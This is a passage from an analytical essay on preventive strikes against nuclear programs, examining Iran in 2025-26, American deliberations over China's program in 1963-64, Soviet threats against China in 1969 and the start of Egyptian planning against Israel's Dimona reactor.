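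An attacker that expects to delay a program through repeated strikes also needs to keep the burden of each campaign low. The first campaign lasted twelve days, but the second led to a conflict that was still going on nine months later. If Iran starts to enrich at Pickaxe Mountain, an attacker launching a third campaign would face a deeper target and an enemy that already knows how to close the Strait of Hormuz.

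### What "weak" means after Iran

Iran still fits premise 1. It had no nuclear weapon, and its air force and air defenses were far weaker than Israel's, let alone those of the United States. But the case shows that size, missiles and dispersed plants give little protection to a state that cannot defend its airspace. "Weak" in this record has to mean unable to stop the attack, because Iran was clearly able to harm the attackers in return.

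Being close to a bomb did not protect Iran either. A state with uranium enriched to 60 percent is close enough to a weapon to alarm its enemies but has no bomb to deter them. Other governments may conclude that stopping just short of a weapon is the worst option, and that a state that gets that far should either turn back or finish quickly and in secret.

The evidence is mixed for premise 3, which attributes restraint to the target's power to retaliate. Israel knew in 2025 that Iran would fire hundreds of missiles at its cities, but the prospect of conventional retaliation on that scale did not deter it from attacking. As with Syria in 2007, Israel judged that it could limit the damage from retaliation and withstand the rest.

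The American decision to attack in 2026 is harder to interpret. Iran's best-known threat was to close the Strait of Hormuz, so Trump must have been warned about it. He may have discounted the warning because Iran had done so little to the United States in 2025. If so, that restraint made the second attack more likely, and the decision is better evidence of a mistaken estimate of r than of willingness to accept a high H.

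Since the summer, the United States has relied mainly on the blockade and has not returned to large-scale bombing, even though the uranium is still missing. Likely reasons include fear of more damage to Gulf oil and shipping, the lack of good targets, the war's unpopularity at home, and Trump's stated belief that economic pressure is working. If fear of retaliation is the main reason, Iran's mines and drones have given it a little of the deterrence that other states get from nuclear weapons, but only after two attacks on Iran had shown what it could do.

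## The United States and China's program, 1963–64

Like Iran in 2025, China in 1963 had no nuclear weapon and faced an enemy with a far stronger air force. The United States spent nearly two years considering an attack on China's nuclear program, then let China test a bomb. Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain that restraint.

Mao Zedong authorized China's nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first, but the aid agreement began to collapse in 1959, before Moscow delivered the sample bomb it had promised. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American documents to trace President John F. Kennedy's alarm. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA, John McCone, that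 Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Kennedy wanted to be ready to act if China did not give up the program.

American officials worried less about a Chinese nuclear attack than about the political effects of a bomb. A 1961 State Department report predicted that a test would make communism look like "the wave of the future" to many Asians, and that China's neighbors would accommodate Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington. CIA analysts also expected a Chinese bomb to encourage other countries to build their own. These concerns resemble the declining state's fear in Fearon's model.

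### The Joint Chiefs' options

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might persuade or force China to sign a nuclear test ban. They replied on April 29 with options that included propaganda, diplomacy and offers of trade. The more forceful options were sabotage or invasion by Taiwan's forces, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear sites and, last, the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target.

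General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". China might not keep a treaty it had been bombed into signing. If the United States acted alone, it also had to expect retaliation and escalation and would struggle to justify the attack abroad. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might lead China to give in quickly rather than escalate, but they doubted that Moscow would cooperate. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, add that the Chiefs overrated Soviet influence in Beijing because they had not grasped how deep the Sino-Soviet split was.

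Nitze had asked about a treaty, so LeMay's memo is weak evidence of what the Chiefs thought bombing could do to the program itself.

### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy hoped to exploit that quarrel. W. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to him in January 1963 that the two superpowers could together make China stop its weapons program, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". In May Bundy proposed a private exchange of views on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin instead wanted to talk about the multilateral force, an American plan to give West Germany and other NATO allies a share in a sea-based nuclear missile force. He said the plan did not make it easier for his government to deal with China's ambitions.

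Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, wrote a paper on "aborting" the Chinese program in steps that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. He believed that Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or greatly changed the multilateral force. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the force, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

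At a White House meeting on June 21, William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that with Soviet help the United States could deal with China, even if that took "an accidental drop on their facilities". The State Department cut this remark when it published the record of the meeting, as Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, Burr (2014) wonders how anyone could have staged such an accident deep in China's interior.

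Harriman reached Moscow on July 14 to negotiate what became the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy instructed him to tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that even a small Chinese arsenal could be very dangerous to everyone. Harriman was also to explore Khrushchev's "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent the Chinese program. The words "accept U.S. action" show that Kennedy would have been content with Soviet tolerance of an American operation.

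Khrushchev offered neither. He played down his dispute with Beijing and said he could not help isolate China while France was also refusing to join the test ban. He did not accept that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union, and predicted that the bomb would make China more restrained, since those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He may have believed this, but he also had a political reason to say it. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow. If word had leaked that Khrushchev was talking to the Americans about attacking another communist state, it would have badly damaged his standing in the communist movement.

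### Commandos from Taiwan and bombers from the United States

Planning continued after the refusal. On July 31 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would cause the "severest impact and delay" to the Chinese program. At a press conference the next day, Kennedy spoke of a "menacing situation" and said he would like to take steps to reduce it.

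Taiwan's government, which still hoped to retake the mainland, was a more willing partner. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader and the head of its security services, visited Washington and proposed commando raids on nuclear sites, with American transport and technical help. Bundy told him that Washington was very interested in anything that might delay the program but that such measures needed careful study. Kennedy was more skeptical when he met Chiang on September 11. He asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, where American analysts thought there was a plutonium reactor, and whether the Chinese would shoot them down. Chiang answered that CIA officials had called the operation feasible the day before. Kennedy did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961, which he thought had been based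 more on hope than on realistic appraisal. McCone and Chiang nevertheless agreed to set up a joint planning group, whose records remain unavailable.

That fall, Taiwanese pilots working under American direction failed to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou. The Americans wanted to know whether the supposed reactor there was running, because a running reactor would have been off limits to attack. Israel later faced the same constraint at Osirak.

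Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was dissatisfied with a bombing plan he saw in early November. By mid-December the Chiefs had a plan for a conventional attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites instead. Burr and Richelson think the Chiefs' superiors undoubtedly ignored this suggestion. William Bundy doubted that any of the options was "really feasible", and the Pentagon passed the problem to the CIA.

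### Robert Johnson's case for living with a Chinese bomb

Until late 1963, American officials had discussed how to stop China from getting the bomb without a thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, wrote that study. In his paper of October 15, 1963, he argued that a Chinese nuclear capability would not alter "the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia for the indefinite future.

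The argument was that American forces could devastate China, but China could not do the same to the United States. Using a nuclear weapon first would invite China's own destruction, so China was very unlikely to do it unless the mainland was under serious attack. A small, vulnerable arsenal might even make Chinese leaders more careful, because they would want to keep it as a deterrent. Even intercontinental missiles would not remove the imbalance, according to passages quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Robert Johnson expected China to continue its border probes and support for revolutionaries much as before.

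He took the political danger more seriously, since a test might frighten China's neighbors into accommodating it. He proposed reassuring them and keeping enough conventional force in Asia to answer Chinese probes without relying on nuclear weapons. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told Bundy that if a nuclear China would remain basically cautious, the United States had less reason to attack it.

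The following spring, Robert Johnson examined the attack itself in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). He assumed that American bombers could put the known production sites, Baotou and the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, out of action without using nuclear weapons. But two other areas might contain plutonium facilities, and even complete photographic coverage of China would not guarantee that analysts had found every facility. A successful attack on the known sites might therefore fail to prevent a nuclear test.

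At best, bombing would stop production for four or five years. After that, the United States would have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. A lasting effect would require destroying China's research laboratories and probably killing its scientists and engineers, but laboratories had no distinctive features visible from the air.

Robert Johnson also looked for a political justification and found none that was likely to work. The United States could try to secure a treaty denying any more countries the right to become nuclear powers, and then enforce it against China. But France would probably not join, the Soviet Union would not accept a rule aimed only at China, and even a treaty with economic sanctions would not authorize bombing. The best justification would be a major Chinese attack on a neighbor, which he thought improbable. He also worried that China could portray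 an American strike as a white country's attempt to keep nonwhite countries militarily inferior.

Covert action seemed the most politically feasible option. The United States had no agents in place who could attack the sites from the ground, and Taiwan could not bomb them without obvious American help. A hundred commandos dropped by air might overwhelm the guards at one installation and disable important equipment before being killed. Commandos would have to raid several sites at once, because China would tighten security everywhere after the first attack. If China retaliated against Taiwan, Washington would have to either escalate or leave its ally to bear the losses.

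One argument for striking early was that once China had a stockpile, an attacker would also have to destroy its airfields and missile sites, and that after a test other governments would increasingly accept China as a nuclear power. Robert Johnson recognized this but concluded that China's nuclear capability did not justify "great political costs or high military risks".

Bundy was not persuaded. In February 1964 he had written on a memo that he was "for it" (the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes this as "for this"). According to the newspaper, the memo was about a possible strike, but Burr and Richelson cannot tell whether Bundy was endorsing an attack or more analysis. In April he complained that a summary of Robert Johnson's views "defused the issue too much". Rusk, who liked those views, sent another summary directly to President Lyndon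 Johnson.

### The decision of September 15, 1964

Satellite photographs taken in early August 1964 showed a tower and instruments at Lop Nur, in China's far west, so American analysts knew it was a test site. On September 15 Rusk, McCone, Bundy and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara met at the State Department and agreed that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would reconsider attacking the nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting for some other reason. They also wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning to China or even joint preventive military action. President Johnson approved all of this later that day.

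Rusk seems to have been resigned to the test. McCone (1964) noted in his *Memorandum for the Record* that Rusk thought the exact date did not matter for policy because a Chinese test was inevitable.

The moment looked promising for another approach to Moscow because Khrushchev had just warned, in a border dispute with China, that the Soviet Union would use all means at its disposal, including modern "weapons of annihilation". But when Bundy met Ambassador Dobrynin on September 25, Dobrynin treated a Chinese nuclear capability as a given. He blamed the quarrel with Beijing on Mao's "personal megalomania", yet said that Chinese weapons had no importance against either superpower. He said a test would have a psychological effect in Asia, but that this did not matter to his government.

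With Moscow unwilling, the administration concentrated on limiting the political impact of a Chinese test. On September 29 the State Department announced that China might soon test a bomb, so that the event would not come as a shock. China tested on October 16, and President Johnson responded with a calm statement reaffirming American commitments in Asia.

### What American intelligence had missed

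American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers' first bombs had. This assumption distorted their view of the whole program. They mistook a uranium-processing plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, partly because it resembled a French one. China's real plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, was years from operation. They knew about the plant at Lanzhou but thought it was too small to make weapons-grade uranium. They did warn in their July 1963 estimate, which the State Department has published as *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, that "the gaps in our information remain substantial".

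Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. In April, when Robert Johnson completed his study, Jiuquan made the first nuclear components for the bomb. On August 19 workers there assembled the test device, including its core, to check the design. A week later American analysts predicted that China would not test before the end of the year, because they believed it lacked the plutonium. On October 15 the CIA thought a test would come within six to eight months. China tested the bomb the next day, and radioactive debris showed that it had used uranium.

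By the time President Johnson decided against a strike, bombing Baotou and Lanzhou could no longer have prevented the first test, though it might still have delayed the bombs that followed. A commando raid on Baotou alone, the simplest operation in Robert Johnson's study, would have missed the plant enriching the uranium. An Osirak-style raid would probably have failed, but not because of Chinese retaliation against the United States.

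### How serious Kennedy was

McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1988 that the White House discussions had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The same year, the historian Gordon Chang published the first documentary account of Kennedy's interest in using force. Records released since then support Chang on the planning. Kennedy's officials asked for attack plans, set up a group with Taiwan and tried to find out whether a reactor was safe to bomb. Bundy had been central to this effort, which gave him a reason to play it down.

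Kennedy's intent is harder to establish. The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had no specific operation in mind when he wrote to Harriman of "action" and was not pressing for a strike. The word could also have covered diplomatic pressure. Foster recalled in August 1964 that Kennedy used to think out loud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them. This recollection is strong evidence that Kennedy was tempted, but not that he had decided to strike. It also shows how little he then knew about the difficulties of such an attack.

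Kennedy's willingness to trade away the multilateral force is better evidence, because he was offering a real diplomatic concession for Soviet help. It suggests that he wanted a joint operation, or at least an American one that Moscow would tolerate. The evidence that he would have attacked without Soviet approval is weaker. His government went on planning after Khrushchev's refusal, but when Chiang gave him a concrete proposal, Kennedy picked out its weaknesses. He died before either the air plan or Robert Johnson's study of an attack was finished, and he probably never saw the earlier paper on the bomb's effects.

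Premise 2 requires that leaders considered a strike and rejected it. President Johnson's decision is the stronger evidence for this because he had the authority to order an attack, and he decided after his advisers had discussed one and while they still had time to recommend it.

### Why the United States held back

American officials objected to every part of the case for a strike. Robert Johnson thought the loss from a Chinese bomb (L) was modest, and that a strike would avert only a small share of it (s) because some sites were unknown and the delay would be short. He expected the political damage (C) to be high. Retaliation (r × H) would probably be limited, but it could start a war. On his estimates, a strike was a bad idea even without the risk of retaliation.

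He feared conventional retaliation, mostly against other countries. China might attack Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. He thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to hit American forces in response to a conventional raid confined to nuclear production sites, though it might threaten to. Soviet leaders could still mistake a large bomber attack for the start of a bigger war.

President Johnson left no ranking of his reasons, but the exceptions his advisers made on September 15 suggest which mattered most to them. They were prepared to consider an attack if China was already at war with the United States, or if Moscow joined in. Either condition would have made an attack easier to justify, and an existing war would have removed the fear of starting one, but neither would have done much about undiscovered sites. The advisers therefore seem to have worried most about starting an unprovoked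 war alone, and less about the strike's technical limits. This inference is uncertain, because they may have kept both possibilities open just to avoid a quarrel with Bundy. Soviet help might not have been enough, either, since Robert Johnson ruled out a bare "power play" as too politically damaging even if the two superpowers carried it out together.

Vietnam made a war with China look especially likely and dangerous. President Johnson wanted to keep China out of that conflict, and when he escalated it in 1965 he avoided steps that might bring China in. Seven weeks after the September decision, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear sites would be worth attacking if the United States began bombing North Vietnam heavily. The president did not take up the idea.

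The election also gave President Johnson a reason to wait. He was running as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, and attacking China weeks before the vote would have ruined that message. But he had also told a journalist that the country could not let Goldwater and "Red China" get the bomb at the same time, so a Chinese test carried some political risk too. Burr and Richelson think it is impossible to determine how much the election mattered. It cannot have been the only reason, since he still refused to attack after he won. Taiwan kept asking for a strike, and one arms control official, George Rathjens, argued in December that Robert Johnson had underrated both the threat and the value of discouraging other countries from following China. In the following weeks, a presidential committee considered using force but did not recommend it.

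Whitlark's explanation, that Kennedy and President Johnson had different beliefs about the spread of nuclear weapons, fits much of this record. But they also had different information. President Johnson had access to an official argument that a Chinese bomb was tolerable and that a strike would achieve little. No one had written such an argument when Kennedy pressed for action.

The case counts against premise 3 if "retaliation" means a nuclear reply from the target. It gives some support to a broader version, in which leaders hold back because they fear a war they cannot limit. China was far weaker than the United States, but it was large, close to exposed American allies and formally allied with the Soviet Union. Iraq in 1981 had no comparable way to widen a war.

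### How the forecasts turned out

The optimists were mostly right about China's conduct. In 1962 analysts at RAND expected a nuclear China to stay "cautious and rational", and in 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that it would avoid "rash military action". On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It did not use them as cover to attack its neighbors. Burr and Richelson judge these forecasts far more accurate than the fears of Kennedy and Bundy. The 1969 border fighting with the Soviet Union is the hardest episode to reconcile with the forecasts.

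The alarming forecasts came largely from the military and its advisers. The Joint Chiefs had expected a more "truculent and militant" China. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which studied the question for the Pentagon, saw a greater risk that China would escalate a war by using nuclear weapons. Nine days before the test, a Pentagon office wrote that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans, a scenario that Burr calls overwrought. In 1965 naval intelligence thought China was only a few years from having submarine-launched missiles, but China did not test one from a submarine until the early 1980s.

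The fear that other countries would imitate China was better founded. After China's test, intelligence reports suggested that the leaders of India and Japan were considering weapons programs. Japan never built a bomb, but India tested a nuclear device in 1974. A strike might have weakened India's motive for a time, as Robert Johnson had acknowledged, but China would probably have rebuilt within a few years.

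The United States kept large forces in Asia to deter China, as Robert Johnson had advised, so China's good record does not prove that its bomb was harmless. Johnson's forecast was also about a small arsenal facing an overwhelmingly stronger one. Kennedy had predicted that China would be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on. He was wrong about the date, since within a decade Richard Nixon was seeking better relations with Beijing, partly because of its nuclear potential. China did become America's main rival much later, for reasons that delaying its first bombs by four or five years would hardly have affected.

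## The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years after its first nuclear test, China again faced the threat of an attack on its nuclear sites, this time from the Soviet Union. By then it had a handful of nuclear weapons it could deliver, which makes this the closest case on record to a preventive strike on a nuclear-armed state. Soviet officials hinted at a strike for months, but none came. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders were considering one or only wanted China to think so.

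*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) reconstructs the crisis from Chinese and Russian memoirs, published documents and American intelligence reports. The central archives in Beijing and Moscow remain hard to use, so the evidence on Soviet intentions is limited.

### From an ambush to nuclear threats

As their alliance broke down in the 1960s, the Soviet Union and China began to quarrel over their border, including hundreds of river islands. The Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the border in 1965 and around 30 by 1969, along with nuclear missiles that had a range of 500 miles. In August 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia and then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Mao Zedong feared that China might be invaded next.

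On March 2, 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, and ambushed a Soviet border patrol. Moscow reported 31 dead. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, puts the number at about 50. Gerson thinks Mao intended a single, limited attack to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders concluded instead that a country willing to attack against such odds might do anything. On March 15 the two armies fought again on the island for nine hours. Soviet forces, which probably started this battle, used tanks, aircraft and about 10,000 artillery rounds.

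China had just killed dozens of Soviet soldiers, although it was much weaker than the Soviet Union, which had a vast nuclear arsenal. Gerson finds that nuclear weapons hardly affected China's decision to attack. Mao wasn't counting on his few bombs for protection, and he didn't expect a small border fight to provoke a nuclear response.

Moscow then offered talks while making nuclear threats. In Mandarin radio broadcasts, it told Chinese listeners that Soviet rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had no nuclear rockets to answer with. When Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao on March 21, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. China put off two formal proposals for border talks. In May it agreed to negotiate, but only if Moscow first admitted that the old border treaties were "unequal", a condition Moscow had rejected in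 1964.

Chen and Wilson write in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos* that the March clashes brought the two countries to the brink of a general war, though Chinese leaders did not think so that spring. On April 3 Premier Zhou Enlai told Mao that the Soviets were making "an empty show of strength".

The pressure grew in the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On August 13 Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the region that contains China's nuclear test site. In July Mao had agreed with a group of senior marshals that a major war was unlikely, and the attack surprised him.

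### China's nascent arsenal

According to American intelligence, China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. The missiles used liquid fuel, which made them slow to prepare for launch, and a capable attacker might have destroyed the whole force on the ground.

Mao had a low opinion of China's nuclear arsenal. In November 1968 he told an Australian communist that China was, "in a sense", still a non-nuclear power and would have to fight any war with conventional weapons. In September 1969 the Chinese marshals warned that some "adventurers" in Moscow wanted to attack while China's nuclear weapons were still under development, which is the usual argument for a preventive strike on a new arsenal. American documents often call such a strike "preemptive", although nobody thought that China was about to launch its missiles.

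### The soundings

Soviet officials also began asking foreigners how they would react to an attack. In April Kosygin's son-in-law remarked in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal, even if that took nuclear weapons.

The most direct question came over lunch in Washington on August 18. Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy whom Burr identifies as a KGB officer, asked William Stearman of the State Department what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman, whose specialty was Vietnam, said he could not predict the response exactly, but he thought the United States would view a major conflict "with considerable concern" and would want to stay out of it. American officials had asked the Soviets much the same question in 1963.

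That summer Moscow also sounded out the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy. The Australian party was sympathetic to China, according to Burr, and was alarmed enough to write and warn other parties. On August 27 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that the Soviets had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe about a strike, but he did not mention Davydov's question.

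On September 16 the *London Evening News* published an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet citizen with close ties to the KGB. Louis wrote that Soviet rockets were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. If the Soviet Union attacked the test site at Lop Nur, he added, "the world would only learn about it afterwards". He also said he saw no noticeable preparations for war in Moscow. Soviet statements followed the same pattern throughout the crisis, making a threat and then denying that anyone had made one.

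### What Washington thought and what it said

American officials disagreed about how seriously to take all this.

| Who | When | View of a Soviet strike |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate | August 12 | "Some chance" of a strike on nuclear and missile sites |
| Allen Whiting, China scholar advising Henry Kissinger | August 16 | Increasingly probable |
| US embassy in Moscow | September 4 | Major escalation unlikely |
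| Secretary of State William Rogers | September 10 | "Substantially less than fifty-fifty" |

Even Rogers, who thought Davydov was merely curious, did not rule out a substantial risk of an attack. His department doubted that Moscow would attack because the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, China would probably rebuild, and the strike might start a long war.

Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", though they might not intend to attack. He also suspected that Moscow was consulting Washington to make China believe the two were working together. In late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean that aircraft are being readied for an attack.

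The United States decided to stay neutral. Some officials saw advantages in a Soviet attack, including William Hyland of Kissinger's staff, who wrote that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China was "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Outside experts advising the State Department warned that an attack would strengthen Mao and destabilize Asia and Europe. On September 29 Kissinger asked Nixon to approve guidance for American diplomats "deploring" reports of a planned strike. Nixon initialed the request, but Burr cannot tell whether the guidance was sent.

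A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that the United States had threatened to retaliate against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson finds no support for this in the American archives. The closest evidence is an interagency group's recommendation to raise the alert level of American forces if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons against China.

American disapproval is a poor explanation for Soviet restraint. Davydov heard only that Washington would be concerned and would want to keep out, a much softer answer than Khrushchev had given Kennedy's envoy. Kissinger used stronger wording after the crisis had begun to ease. Soviet leaders may still have worried that an attack would push China toward the United States. Their threats were already having that effect, and Beijing was signaling to Washington that it was interested in better relations.

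### Why China agreed to talk

Chinese leaders ignored the nuclear threats in March, but by late August they believed them. Gerson attributes the change partly to the clash in Xinjiang but mainly to news that Moscow had been consulting other governments. He writes that Beijing ordered war preparations as soon as it learned of Helms's remarks.

The dates make this doubtful. The first order, which set up a group to prepare for air raids and evacuations, is dated August 27, the day Helms spoke. Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, and the newspaper reports that Gerson cites began to appear on August 28. The first order may well have been a response to the fighting in Xinjiang and to soundings Beijing already knew about. A second order, on August 28, mobilized the border regions and told rival political groups to stop fighting each other. Burr notes that Mao also wanted to restore control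 at home after three years of the Cultural Revolution, so the war scare was useful to him.

Chinese leaders nonetheless feared a Soviet attack. When Kosygin proposed a meeting in September, Mao took several days to agree. Some Chinese leaders suspected that Kosygin's plane would carry commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia. Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport on September 11. Zhou told him that China was preoccupied with problems at home and wanted no war, and that Moscow knew how limited China's nuclear weapons were. But he warned that if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end".

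The meeting reassured the Chinese only briefly. On rereading the minutes, they noticed that Kosygin had never ruled out a nuclear strike. They expected an attack on October 1, China's National Day, and then around October 20, when formal talks were due to start. Mao left for Wuhan. Lin Biao, the defense minister, feared that the Soviet delegation's plane might carry nuclear weapons. On October 18, without asking Mao first, he put China's missile force on alert for the only time in its history.

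The plane landed without incident, and the talks opened on October 20. China had dropped its demand that Moscow first call the treaties unequal, and CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched". Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make another state do something. The success was limited because the border negotiations continued for decades.

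### A real option or a bluff

The evidence that the Soviet Union nearly attacked China comes largely from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He said that Defense Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use multi-megaton weapons to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". According to Shevchenko, Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that a massive attack would mean world war, and that a few bombs would not destroy a country of China's size but would start an endless fight. The Hoover Institution likewise describes Moscow as "seriously considering a nuclear strike". The bomber exercises and the grounding of the air force fit this account, but a government that only wanted to frighten China would have taken the same steps.

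Shevchenko is an imperfect witness. In September 1969, while at the United Nations, he told an American diplomat that Moscow would not hesitate to use large nuclear weapons against China, but Burr observes that he appears much less hawkish in his memoir. Either he was passing on an official threat in 1969, or he later made himself look more moderate than he had been.

Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, though he assumes that planners examined one. He thinks Moscow may have given more thought to a conventional attack on China's nuclear sites. He believes it made the threats mainly to get China to negotiate. An American intelligence estimate reached the same conclusion in 1971. France's foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, had already told Nixon in September 1969 that Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff".

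The way Moscow made its threats supports Gerson. A government hoping to destroy ten or so missiles has good reason to keep quiet, since a warning lets the target move or hide them. Soviet officials instead spent the summer talking to people likely to tell Beijing, including a party friendly to it. China used the time to disperse aircraft, build shelters and move air defenses, and India's foreign ministry believed that China was also moving nuclear facilities to Tibet. Kennedy, who did want help with a strike in 1963, approached Khrushchev privately. Davydov's question was also private, so it could have been sincere. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was testing American reactions to a real plan, helping to intimidate China, or both.

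The threat may also have been conditional. Soviet leaders could have been undecided in August and prepared to attack if China kept raiding the border and refusing to talk. If so, China prevented the strike by agreeing to negotiate, and its power to retaliate may have had little to do with it. The CIA's *The Evolution of Soviet Policy in the Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* offers another reason for restraint: China's border probes were too small to provoke a large counterattack.

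Premise 2 depends on documented cases of leaders rejecting a strike, as President Johnson did in 1964. For 1969, the evidence is a defector's account of an argument among Soviet officials, and no Politburo decision is known. China fits the premise better as a target in 1969 than in 1964 because it had nuclear weapons by then, but the evidence that anyone with authority rejected a strike is weaker.

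### How small an arsenal can deter

A calculation shows why even ten weapons might be enough. Suppose an attacker knows where all ten are and each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 65 percent |
| 95 percent | 40 percent |
| 99 percent | 10 percent |

An attacker that misses only one weapon in twenty still runs a 40 percent risk that China will have something left to fire. The risk of losing a city would be lower, because a surviving weapon would still have to launch and reach its target. But if the attacker has failed to find one of the weapons, that weapon would survive however accurate the strike was. The State Department and the CIA both thought such doubts would weigh on Soviet leaders.

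The Soviet military apparently did not share these doubts. Gerson, drawing partly on Lyle Goldstein, who used this crisis to study whether new arsenals deter, reports that most Soviet specialists did not expect China's arsenal to survive a first strike. They worried that the Chinese army might invade the Soviet Far East, where the Trans-Siberian Railroad and cities such as Vladivostok and Khabarovsk lay near the border, or draw Soviet troops into an endless guerrilla war. Some officials in Moscow thought that only nuclear weapons could stop a mass invasion and suggested laying nuclear mines along the border.

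China's leaders relied on the same fear. They threatened a "people's war", in which 700 million Chinese would resist any attack, and said little about their missiles. China carried out two nuclear tests within a week in late September, one of them thermonuclear, and some scholars regard these as a warning to Moscow. But Beijing delayed announcing them until October and gave them little publicity, although it had advertised earlier tests. If China's leaders had trusted their arsenal to protect the country, they would have had good reason to publicize the tests more.

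If Moscow really considered a strike, the case supports premise 3, that the target's power to retaliate explains restraint, but mostly through conventional retaliation. China had the same huge army in 1964, when the United States also decided against attacking it. The comparison is rough because the attackers and circumstances differed, but it provides no evidence that China's bomb prevented a Soviet strike.

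If the threat was a bluff, the absence of a strike is not evidence for or against deterrence, because there was no attack to deter. Even so, Chinese leaders did not feel safe behind their nuclear weapons. They believed that a stronger nuclear power might strike their arsenal, so they left the capital and gave up a negotiating position. China's bomb also did not stop Soviet troops from killing Chinese soldiers in August.

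A bluff like this can cause a nuclear war. Lin's alert raised the risk of an accidental launch, and Gerson points out that Moscow might have detected the preparations, taken them for the start of an attack and struck first. That strike would have been preemptive, and the Soviet Union's own threats would have led to it.

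## Egyptian and Soviet planning against Israel's Dimona reactor

On June 5, 1967, two years before the Sino-Soviet crisis, Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. For three weeks, Israeli leaders had feared that Egypt was about to bomb their nuclear reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. The war soon showed that Egypt, the state considering an attack on the reactor, was weaker than Israel.

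### The reactor and Nasser's threats

Israel built the Dimona reactor with French help, and its existence became public in December 1960. An underground plant beside it could separate plutonium for weapons. Avner Cohen, in *Crossing the Threshold*, dates the start of operations to 1963 or 1964 and thinks Israel could have tested a bomb in the second half of 1966. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol ruled out a test, partly because it might provoke Egypt into an all-out war.

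In 1960 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, pledged a "preventive war" to stop Israel from developing nuclear weapons, and in early 1966 he publicly threatened war again. Israeli intelligence officers doubted that he would start a war, especially while his army was bogged down in Yemen, but they thought an air raid on Dimona alone was a realistic threat.

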